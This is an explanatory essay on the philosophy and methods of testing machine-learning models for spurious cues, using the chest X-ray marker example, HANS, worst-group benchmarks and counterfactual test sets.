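# Does testing a model's robustness require a prior guess about which features it uses?

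## What is the dispute about models that are right for the wrong reasons?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Developers collect cases with known answers, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A training procedure then adjusts a program, called the model, until its outputs match the labels. The developers then test the model on labelled cases they kept out of training. If it does well on those, they have some reason to rely on it for patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

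A model trained to detect disease in images can do well on a test for a bad reason. The labels may correlate with something in the images that has nothing to do with disease, and training will lead the model to use whatever lowers the error. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a good record of correct answers, under varied enough conditions, is all a user needs. Others hold that a user also needs some account of why the answers are right. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a tester can expose a model's bad reason without first guessing what it is.

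### A model that reads the marker

The usual example, recounted by Bell and Wang (2026) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, is a 2018 study in which Zech and colleagues examined models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians lay a small metal token on the patient, which shows in the corner of the film. Its placement differs slightly between hospitals. Using heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output, the researchers found that the model had learned to detect the token. The token's position indicates which hospital took the film, and therefore how common pneumonia is among that hospital's films.

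Suppose a dataset contains chest X-rays of 500 patients from each of two hospitals, North and South. At North, 450 of the patients have pneumonia and the marker is on the left of the X-ray. At South, 50 have pneumonia and the marker is on the right. One model detects cloudy patches in the lungs and is 90 per cent accurate at each hospital, both for patients with pneumonia and for those without. Another outputs "pneumonia" whenever the marker is on the left. It classifies 450 patients correctly at each hospital, so it is also 90 per cent accurate.

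A feature is any property of the input that a model's output can depend on, such as cloudiness in the lungs, the position of the marker, or the brightness of the film. The right feature is one that should determine the answer, here the signs of disease in the lungs. The marker is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the correct answer in the data at hand but has no proper connection with it. A model relies on a feature when changing that feature would change its outputs. Its outputs can also correlate with a feature it doesn't rely on. The lung model predicts pneumonia more often when the marker is on the left, because more of those patients are ill, but moving the marker would change only the marker model's outputs. Real models are rarely this clear-cut, and one model may rely on both features to different degrees.

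Ordinary training minimises average error, which doesn't measure which features a model uses, so nothing in the procedure favours the lungs. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one they get. A bright piece of metal in a fixed place is much easier to learn than a faint shadow, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that standard training will prioritise a spurious cue when it is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn than the right feature.

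Testing the model on more films from North and South will not reveal the difference either. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, sets out what such a test does guarantee. The guarantee assumes that pairs of films and labels, (X, Y), are drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution P. The accuracy of a model f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair from P. If nobody used the test cases to choose the model, the share of correct answers on N of them is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the estimate is off by δ or more to 2exp(−2Nδ²). For 1,000 films and an error of five percentage points, that bound is about 1.3 per cent.

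This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only accuracy under P. Both models are 90 per cent accurate under P, so a bigger test set would only measure their equal accuracy more precisely. The models make mistakes on different films, and all of the marker model's mistakes are on healthy patients at North and ill patients at South. But somebody has to sort the mistakes by hospital or by marker to notice this pattern, and if the marker always matched the diagnosis, there would be no mistakes to sort.

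The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. A new hospital, a new scanner or a change in the disease can cause such a shift. Grote and colleagues mention the virus that causes COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Suppose the two X-ray models are used at a third hospital, East, where half the patients have pneumonia and the marker is always on the left. The marker model would classify every patient as ill and be right half the time. The lung model would still be right for nine patients in ten, if cloudy patches look the same at East.

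Not every shift has this effect. At a fourth hospital, West, the marker is again always on the left, but 90 per cent of the patients have pneumonia. The marker model labels every patient ill there too, and scores 90 per cent. West may differ from North and South in its scanners, its staff and the age of its patients, but these differences don't lower the model's score, because the marker's position still matches the diagnosis about as often as before.

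### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, meaning that two things occur together by chance or because a third thing causes both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. In a first round of 65 papers, Bell and Wang found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers usually called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to hold in unseen data, a person doing the same task would not use it, or using it would cause social or ethical harm.

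The metal token can fairly be called spurious in every sense of the word, which hides the fact that a feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the link between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A statistician would call this link spurious because neither causes the other, and the moon's phase drives both. But the link is stable, so a forecaster could use it to predict changes in the tide reasonably well.

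In the dispute about testing, the relevant sense of "spurious" is closest to "irrelevant", meaning that the cue has no proper connection with the answer. Deciding what counts as proper takes a judgement about the task, which for chest X-rays comes from medicine. Under this definition, it is an open question whether a model that relies on a spurious cue will fail anywhere a tester looks, or anywhere it will ever be used. If "spurious" instead meant "fails on unseen data", every such model would be unreliable somewhere by definition, and the claim that testing elsewhere can catch it would be trivial.

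### Reliabilism and explanationism

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) is the classic statement of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Sight, memory and good reasoning are generally reliable in this sense, while wishful thinking and guesswork produce many errors. The process need not be perfect, and the believer need not know that the belief is justified or be able to say why. Goldman left two points imprecise that matter for machine learning. First, "tendency" might mean how often the process succeeds in the actual long run, or it might also cover realistic situations that never arise. Second, any process can be described more broadly or more narrowly, its reliability can differ between descriptions, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing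 between them. The marker model, for example, is 90 per cent reliable at "diagnosing films from North and South" but much less reliable at "diagnosing chest films".

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person could check. They argued for computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. The evidence of reliability can come from outside the simulation, for instance from comparison with measurements. Unlike Goldman, they also required that a researcher who counts a checking procedure as reliable be able to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medical AI. In their example, an imagined system calculates doses of chemotherapy,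 and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow how it arrived at the figure. They leave the decision whether to give the dose to clinical judgement. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, and denies that high predictive accuracy is enough to establish it.

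The opposing view, which can be called explanationism, holds that relying on a model's output also requires some account of why the model gets it right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on working out the internal mechanisms of neural networks, compares a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy. It argues that belief should rest on the content of explanations and not merely on the model's track record. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) likewise hold that trustworthy deep learning needs explanations, though they think that current methods of producing them often mislead and need checks of their own.

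A related argument concerns knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a justified true belief but does not know the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, suggests that the user of a diagnostic model may be in a similar position if the model relies partly on how the patient was standing. The model could be right most of the time and still not give the user knowledge. Vandenburgh proposes that the model should use the right features and should still be right if circumstances had been somewhat different. This requirement applies more to the model than to anyone's explanation of it, so it supports the complaint about the marker but does not quite establish explanationism.

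Some calls for explanation rest on other grounds and can be set aside here. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* is about the moral justification for deploying a model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people often make poor decisions with accurate but opaque systems, and expressly does not claim that justified belief requires explanations. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make a concession that is more awkward for the explanationist. They deny that a reliable model, even with a faithful explanation of its workings, can by itself show how a disease or any other phenomenon is structured. But they agree with the reliabilist that plain prediction, such as when an X-ray model only has to pick out who is ill, requires no account of why.

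### The exchange

The explanationist begins with the marker model, which scores as well on held-out films as a model that relies on the lungs. A doctor who knew how it worked would not use it, so a good score is not enough reason to use a model. Before finding out, the doctor seems to have lacked precisely an explanation of why the outputs were right.

The reliabilist accepts the example but thinks the mistake was to test the marker model only on films from North and South. The model fails at East, so it is an unreliable way to diagnose chest films, and testing it there would show the failure in its score without any theory of its inner workings. Vandenburgh argues against basing trust on reliability alone, but still counts it a virtue of this approach that it replaces inspecting a model's reasoning with something people can measure. For the reliabilist, a strange heatmap is a problem only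 to the extent that it leads to errors in practice.

The explanationist asks how the tester knew to go to East and not to West, since both are new hospitals. The marker model scores 50 per cent at one and 90 per cent at the other because the relation between marker and disease differs, and a tester would be unlikely to check that relation without already suspecting the marker. Schuster and Boge argue more generally that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence from testing is sufficient, and diverse enough, for trust. Grote and colleagues, who take neither side, observe that people often know too little about the causes at work in a field to tell a spurious relationship from a meaningful one. They describe making robust models as a process of trial and error that draws on domain knowledge, outside data and explanation methods.

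A tester can guess which cue a model uses without having an account of the model, so the question proves less than it may seem to. A radiographer who knows how hospitals make films could suspect the marker without having seen the model. A tester with no suspicion at all might also visit ten hospitals and happen to include East. To win the argument outright, the explanationist would have to show both that adequate testing needs a guess and that the guess has to come from an explanation of how the model works.

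The reliabilist can appeal to Goldman's point that a belief may be justified without anybody knowing that it is. If the model is in fact reliable, the doctor's belief is justified even if the testing was haphazard. This may save the theory of justification, but it is little use to a hospital that has to decide whether to adopt the model. Durán and Formanek cannot give this reply, because they require reasons for trusting the checking procedure itself. On their version, a tester who chose the hospitals blindly would still need some reason to think that those hospitals included the conditions under which the model fails.

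## Does choosing a targeted test already need a guess about the cue?

Choosing a targeted test requires a guess about the cue, because a targeted test is by definition built to break the link between a named cue and the correct answer. This is a weak requirement, though, since the guess can be very vague and the test can also break a link that the tester knows nothing about.

### Robust to what?

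Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model "robust" is incomplete until the speaker has specified four things. The target T is whatever should stay stable, usually the model's accuracy in use. The modifier M is what changes, such as the hospital that supplies the films. The domain D is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance α is the largest change in the target that the user will accept. T is robust to M when

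for all m in D, d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α.

Here d measures the distance between two values of T. The notation do(M = m) comes from the study of causation and means setting M to the value m. Nobody has to make these changes in practice, as long as the target would stay stable if somebody did.

If the target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital and the tolerance is five percentage points, the marker model from the earlier example is robust over the domain of North, South and West, because it is 90 per cent accurate at all three. It isn't robust if the domain also includes East, where it is 50 per cent accurate. The formula requires every m in the domain to pass, so the model fails if it falls short at one hospital, however few patients go there. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether a model is robust, because they have chosen different domains.

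Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. They think a universal domain makes little sense, since every model's accuracy drops under some distribution. A tester therefore always has to choose something in advance, but the choice need not concern a cue. For example, a tester can choose "all the hospitals in this region" as the domain without specifying any feature of the films.

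### What lowers the score

Suppose a model decides a share w of its cases by a cue and the rest by the right feature. Let c be the cue's agreement with the label, meaning the proportion of cases in which it points to the correct answer, and let r be the same for the right feature. The model's accuracy is then wc + (1 − w)r. If a test changes the agreements to c′ and r′ while w stays the same, accuracy falls by

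w(c − c′) + (1 − w)(r − r′).

With w = 0.4, a cue that agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time and a right feature that agrees 90 per cent of the time, accuracy is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 90 = 92 per cent. Different tests have different effects on it:

| Test | Cue's agreement | Right feature's agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conditions, cue left alone | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Cue made uninformative | 50% | 90% | 74% |
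| Cue reversed | 5% | 90% | 56% |
| Right feature harder to see | 95% | 60% | 74% |

The first row corresponds to a hospital like West. Testing the model at fifty such hospitals would not help.

Reversing the cue lowers the score twice as much as making it uninformative, so it is the more sensitive test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses this test to compare ways of training models not to rely on a cue. It varies how often the cue matches the label in training, then tests on data where they match only 5 per cent of the time. On an artificial set of handwritten digits, these methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training until the cue matched the label in more than 85 per cent of the training data. The benefits were clearer at 95 and 98 per cent, which suggests that the ordinary model relied on the cue mainly when it was almost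 always right.

The share w also matters. If a model decides only one case in twenty by the cue, making the cue uninformative lowers its accuracy by little more than two percentage points. A hospital that tolerates a five-point drop would pass that model, perhaps reasonably.

As the last row of the table shows, readers cannot tell from the overall score whether a test broke the cue or made the right feature less reliable. A new scanner that blurs the lungs could lower the right feature's agreement to 60 per cent, and the model would score 74 per cent, the same as if the test had broken the cue. The formula is also a simplification, since real models often combine several features to decide a single case. This matters when a model has many cues to choose from.

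### Design, detection and interpretation

The formula does not depend on what the tester believes. A test exposes a cue only if it lowers the cue's agreement with the label, but the tester need not know that it does. A test might need a hypothesis for design, detection or interpretation. Design is choosing what to change. Detection is whether that change exposes a cue the model relies on, which depends on the model and the data, not on anyone's guess. Interpretation is working out what the score means.

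On ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a drop in accuracy was detected before anyone had guessed the cue behind it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. By accident, none of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use to measure accuracy, has one. ResNet-50, a standard image model, was right on only 48 per cent of those cartons, compared with 76 per cent of validation photographs overall.

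Yet a low score on one class out of a thousand is weak evidence, because cartons might just be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues used heatmaps to show that the model was attending to the watermark, then built a targeted test by laying a similar watermark over every validation photograph. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across the models they tried, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Designing the accidental test had required no hypothesis, but somebody had to suspect the watermark to explain the result.

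How well we need to understand a drop in performance depends on the decision. A hospital that tests a model on its own films and gets 50 per cent can reject it without knowing why it failed, but needs some idea of the cause to judge whether the model will also do badly elsewhere. Similarly, a good score is reassuring about other places only if the test broke the correlations between cues and labels that might not hold there.

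The hypothesis behind a design can also be more or less specific. A tester who suspects the position of the marker can move the marker. One who suspects only that staff or equipment add something to the edges of the film can black out the edges, which removes the marker and any printed text. One who thinks only that hospitals differ in some way can collect films from a new hospital. A vaguer hypothesis allows for more possible cues, but the resulting test is less certain to break any particular cue's link, and films from West would not break the marker's link at all.

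Even a tester who suspects a specific cue may have to test for it indirectly. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) concerns models that distinguish synthetic speech from real recordings. Ideally, a test would alter only the suspected artefact, but nobody can isolate it in the sound wave. For each suspected shortcut, the framework instead makes a related change to the recording, such as adding noise, inserting fragments without speech or filtering out some frequencies. It assumes that these changes cannot alter the traces left by speech synthesis, which are the right feature here. Even if that is true, noise could make the traces harder for a model to detect. A drop in accuracy would then come partly from the model's reliance on the right feature, as in the last row of the table.

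### A test of three named shortcuts

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a clear case of a test that began with a specific guess. HANS tests models that read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by noticing that the first sentence contains all the important words of the second. A model that relied on the shared words would also conclude, wrongly, that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge".

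McCoy and colleagues named three shortcuts of this sort. A model using the lexical overlap shortcut predicts that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. With the subsequence shortcut, it predicts that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. With the constituent shortcut, it predicts that a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

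For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates in which the shortcut gives the correct answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. Any noun could plausibly go with any verb, so a model could not succeed by spotting absurd sentences. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs they had trained the models on.

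All four models nearly always answered "entailment", whether or not it was correct. Their accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs, and on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, was as follows:

| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
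| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT (pretrained on a large body of text) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that guessed at random on these sentences would score about 50 per cent. Scores near zero are much better evidence of a shortcut, because the formula predicts them when w is close to 1 and the test reverses the cue completely. McCoy and colleagues also gave some of the examples to people, in case the sentences were simply too difficult. Crowdworkers averaged 76 per cent and did about equally well whether or not the first sentence entailed the second. Three people trained in linguistics averaged 97 per cent.

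The guess had two sources. One was a count of the training data, where 2,158 pairs supported lexical overlap and 261 contradicted it. The imbalance was greater for the other two shortcuts, at 1,274 to 72 and 1,004 to 58. Anyone with the data could have made this count without a trained model. The other source was the design of the models. DA ignores word order, so it seemed likely to rely on lexical overlap, while a model built around grammatical structure seemed more likely to adopt the constituent shortcut. All four models failed on all three shortcuts, so the count alone would have been enough reason to build the test. This weakens the explanationist's case a little, because a useful guess came from studying the data and the task, without an account of how any particular model reached its answers.

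Ordinary training still produces models that fail HANS, even though the test is old. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, averaged over three training runs, scored 9.5 per cent on the misleading examples of lexical overlap. The standard deviation was 9.8 points, so models with the same design and data can differ considerably in how much they rely on the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen language models trained on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2 and 45.1 per cent on all the misleading examples together. Because these models had little training data, their scores are not a measure of the best current models.

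### Sorting cases by a named cue

A targeted test can sometimes use existing data. The films from North and South can be split into four groups by whether the patient is ill and whether the marker is on the left. The marker model's accuracy in the worst group is zero, while the lung model's is 90 per cent.

Many benchmarks work this way. Ye and colleagues define each group as a combination of a label and a value of the spurious cue, and the worst-group error as the highest average error in any group. In Waterbirds, a standard example, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the cue is whether the background shows water or land. In CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. Somebody chose these cues and labelled every image for them, and the worst-group error can't be computed without those labels.

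*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to a system that predicts which of two research ideas will work better. The researchers suspected that the system might favour the more complicated idea, so they compared its accuracy on pairs where that idea had won with its accuracy on pairs where it had lost. They designed three such comparisons by hand and had a language model propose more. The differences were small, which is evidence that the system does not rely on the features they tested.

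A cue can vary across a dataset and have labels, yet still be a poor choice for a test. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that an ordinary model did almost equally well on every group in ImageNetBG, a benchmark meant to expose reliance on backgrounds. The standard deviation between groups was 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

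Results on one benchmark may also be a bad guide to another. The training method that did best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To see why, Bell and colleagues trained a second model with extra weight on the rare groups and measured how much better it predicted the worst group's labels than the ordinary model did. The logarithm of the ratio of the second model's likelihood to the ordinary model's was 2.39 on CelebA and 1.32 on Waterbirds but −0.47 on NICO++, so the named cue doesn't seem to be the main difficulty on NICO++. A low worst-group score is therefore not always evidence that a model relies on the cue that defines the groups.

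*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that a high score on this kind of evaluation mainly confirms that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and does not establish that it uses the features that matter. A model with equal accuracy in all four groups of films might still be relying on the scanner's age, if that age is unrelated to the marker's position.

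### Cues that a good model should use

A tester who has correctly guessed a cue and can change it must still decide whether the model's answer should stay the same. It should when the cue is the metal marker, because moving the marker doesn't change the patient's condition. But for many other features that researchers call spurious, the answer should change.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) explain the difference with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the correct label, given an example that has both the feature and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label, given an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review is low on both, since swapping "Spielberg" for another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.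 The word "not" has high necessity, because removing it from a sentence will often reverse the correct answer, but low sufficiency, because adding it doesn't always produce a contradiction.

In the terms used here, the director's name is a spurious cue, while "not" is part of the right feature and causes errors only when a model uses it alone. The two need opposite tests. For the name, a tester can edit it and check that the output stays the same. The same test on "not" would fail a model that understood the sentence and pass one that ignored negation. The appropriate test for "not" keeps the word and changes the rest of the sentence, to see whether the model takes the rest into account. HANS has this form, since every pair has complete overlap but only half are entailments. So the tester must guess the cue and also know its proper role in the task, and knowing that role requires knowledge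 of language or medicine, not of the model.

Tests of this second form are harder to interpret, because changing the correct answer while keeping the cue means changing something else, and the model may have trouble with that other change. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this by testing for reliance on lexical overlap with both HANS and ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80 per cent of the words in the second sentence also appear in the first. On the pairs that were not entailments, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2 per cent on HANS and 93.6 per cent on MNLI, while the smaller BERT-base scored 12.9 and 82.5 per cent.

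They attribute much of the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". If they are right, HANS exaggerates the models' reliance on overlap. But the MNLI figure may make the models look better than they are. McCoy and colleagues examined the 261 training pairs that contradict lexical overlap and found that 133 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second. A model could learn to handle such pairs by detecting the negation, which would be another shortcut. Defining overlap more precisely would not resolve the dispute over the two figures, because the dispute is about what else differs between the two sets of sentences.

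### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Developers who find a cue usually try to train the model out of using it, so the next test is run on a different model. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background, next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time.

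An ordinary model was 97.6 per cent accurate when the cues were as common as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 when only the object was. When both were misleading it fell by 69.2, far more than the other two losses combined. Somebody who thought of only one cue, and tested it while the other still indicated the right answer, would have seen only a moderate weakness.

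Li and colleagues then tried several methods that use labels for a cue to reduce a model's reliance on it. One method discards training images until all the groups are equally common. When it used only background labels, it removed the loss from misleading backgrounds, but the loss from misleading objects rose from 11.3 to 36.4 points. When it used only object labels, the loss from misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. In both cases, a developer who retested only the labelled cue would have seen a clear improvement.

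McCoy and colleagues had found something similar. They fixed BERT's failures by retraining it with added examples like those in HANS, but in one experiment they left out the passive examples that were entailments and kept passive examples that were not. BERT's accuracy on the omitted type fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "not entailed".

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why removing a cue can have this effect. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a weight, and the answer is correct when the features pointing the right way outweigh those pointing the wrong way. Say that the right feature has weight 1 and the background and object have weight 2 each. If only the object is misleading, the model is right, because 1 + 2 is more than 2. Now suppose that developers train the model on edited images with random backgrounds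 until the background's weight is zero. The model then gets the same images wrong, by 1 to 2, because the background no longer compensates for the object, whose weight hasn't changed.

More encouragingly, the theory also implies that the accuracy of the worst group never falls as developers deal with more cues. When both cues are misleading, for example, the margin improves from −3 to −1. The UrbanCars results fit this. With labels for the background, accuracy rose from about 29 to 57 per cent on images where both cues mislead, even as the object became a bigger problem by itself. Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Dealing with the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark misled, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Dealing with both raised it to 98.2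 per cent.

Saying that "removing one cue strengthens another" can be misleading, because sometimes the model uses the second cue no more than before and just no longer has the first to rely on. The distinction matters little for testing, since in either case a cue that was harmless before retraining can cause errors afterward.

Even a correct guess about the cue can fail to produce a positive result. Alavi gave a model eight cues for telling cats from dogs, including a coloured tint and a border around the picture. One test randomised one cue at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. In three of five training runs it detected none of the cues, because the other seven were usually enough to keep the answer the same. In those runs, a tester who looked only at answers could have named each cue in turn and still concluded that the model relied on none of them. A more sensitive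 test, which measured how far the model's numerical score moved, detected all eight. The result therefore depends on whether the definition of reliance counts the score or only the answer as the model's output.

Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error that holds with a chosen level of confidence. To calculate it, a tester measures the model's error on ordinary data and how often each type of edit changes its answer, then allows for edits that accidentally altered the right feature. The limit covers any mixture of ordinary images and images with a single valid edit, but not images with several edits or cues that none of the edits changes.

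## Can a test be built from knowledge of the right feature alone?

Knowing which feature should determine the answer is enough to build a test, as long as testers can change that feature. A tester could take a chest film of healthy lungs, add the signs of pneumonia and leave the rest of the film as it was. The correct answer changes, but the marker, the hospital and any cue nobody has thought of stay the same. A model that relies only on those unchanged cues will give the same answer for both films, so it will get exactly one right.

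This is a counterfactual test, which changes one aspect of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. It is probably the reliabilist's best way to avoid naming a cue, because the tester needs to know about pneumonia but nothing about the model.

### Counting pairs

If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are correct, a model that decides every case by unedited cues gets 50 per cent of the films right and 0 per cent of the pairs. If it decides 40 per cent of the pairs by such cues and classifies the rest perfectly, it gets 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 per cent of the films right, but only 60 per cent of the pairs. In general, if such cues decide a share w of the pairs and the model classifies the rest perfectly, it is right on 1 − w/2 of the films and 1 − w of the pairs. The accuracy on films is the same as when a cue becomes uninformative, but here the edit makes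 every untouched cue uninformative at once.

Changing only the right feature helps when cues compensate for one another. In the UrbanCars images, the ordinary model failed badly only when the background and the second object were both misleading. A tester who swapped the city car for a country car and changed nothing else would usually make both cues misleading at once, without having thought of either.

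However, a model can fail a pair without relying on a cue. The lung model is right nine times in ten, so if its mistakes fell at random, it would get both films right in only 81 per cent of pairs. A model can also get both films right while relying partly on a cue. If the right feature has weight 3 in its decision and the marker has weight 2, the model will be right about both films but may still go wrong when the signs of disease are faint.

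A model can also fail the pairs and still work well in use. The marker model is 90 per cent accurate at West, but it would fail every pair made from West's films. A reliabilist who cares only about West could disregard those failures.

### Edited reviews and sentences

Language researchers adopted the method early. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on about 1,700 original reviews, was right on 80 per cent of the originals it had not seen and 51 per cent of the rewritten versions. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of complaint. The crowdworkers had left such words alone because a film's genre doesn't determine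 whether the reviewer liked it. They didn't need to know that a model might use genre. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4 to 82.2 per cent.

The arithmetic can be checked in another case from the same experiment. The task was again to compare two sentences, but with three possible answers: the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One model saw only the second sentence and was still right 69.0 per cent of the time. Editors then rewrote the first sentence twice, once for each of the other two answers. The model could not see the change, so its answer stayed the same. It was therefore wrong on both versions of any example it had originally got right, and right on one of the two versions of the rest. The expected accuracy was (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5 per cent, and the measured accuracy was 15.4 per cent.

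In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts, preferably the dataset's creators, edit the test items. A contrast set is a test item plus a few slightly altered versions, most of which have a different correct answer. The experts list the abilities the dataset is supposed to measure, then write edits that call on those abilities, without consulting a model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the RoBERTa language model scored 86.1 per cent on the original test and 71.1 per cent on the edited questions. It got every question right in 59.0 per cent of the sets. This measure is stricter than a score on pairs, because each set had about five edited questions and one mistake failed the whole set.

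Gardner and colleagues got their most striking result from a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". The program handled both versions correctly in only 17.3 per cent of cases, although there were just two plausible answers. It seems to have consistently preferred one word or the other, whatever came after "with". The researchers doubt that ordinary test data would have exposed this.

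The edited items might be harder than the originals, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that other members of the team had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

A reliabilist can use such tests without agreeing with Vandenburgh that knowledge requires being right for the right reasons, because the edited items are just more cases that a model can get right or wrong.

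### Walking to the car wash

The method still finds faults in recent models. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Researchers began to collect similar questions and count correct answers. But a model might answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to bring the car, or because it always picks the more cautious option.

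To separate these, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, made CORE-100, a set of 100 paired questions. In one version an unstated constraint applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, means that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Human raters had to agree that the better choice was different in the two versions. These are the results for four of the ten models, with the raters for comparison:

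| | Correct when the constraint applies | Correct when it is removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93.3% |

All ten models did better on the first kind of question than on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when only the first kind counted and fourth on the average. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious option in both versions. Testing only the versions where the constraint applied would not have revealed this problem.

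A further experiment shows that pairs can miss a model's reliance on distance. The researchers asked about the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a coffee shop, where distance ought to matter. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving to the car wash at every distance and walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so it would have passed a pair made from those two errands. But its preference for driving to the car wash grew with distance much as it did for the coffee shop. The researchers found this only by varying distance, a cue they had named.

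### Taking the right feature away

The converse test removes the information that should determine the answer and checks whether a model can still answer correctly. If it can, something else in the input must indicate the answer. For natural language inference, the tester needs to know only that the answer should depend on both sentences, a principle stated in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018).

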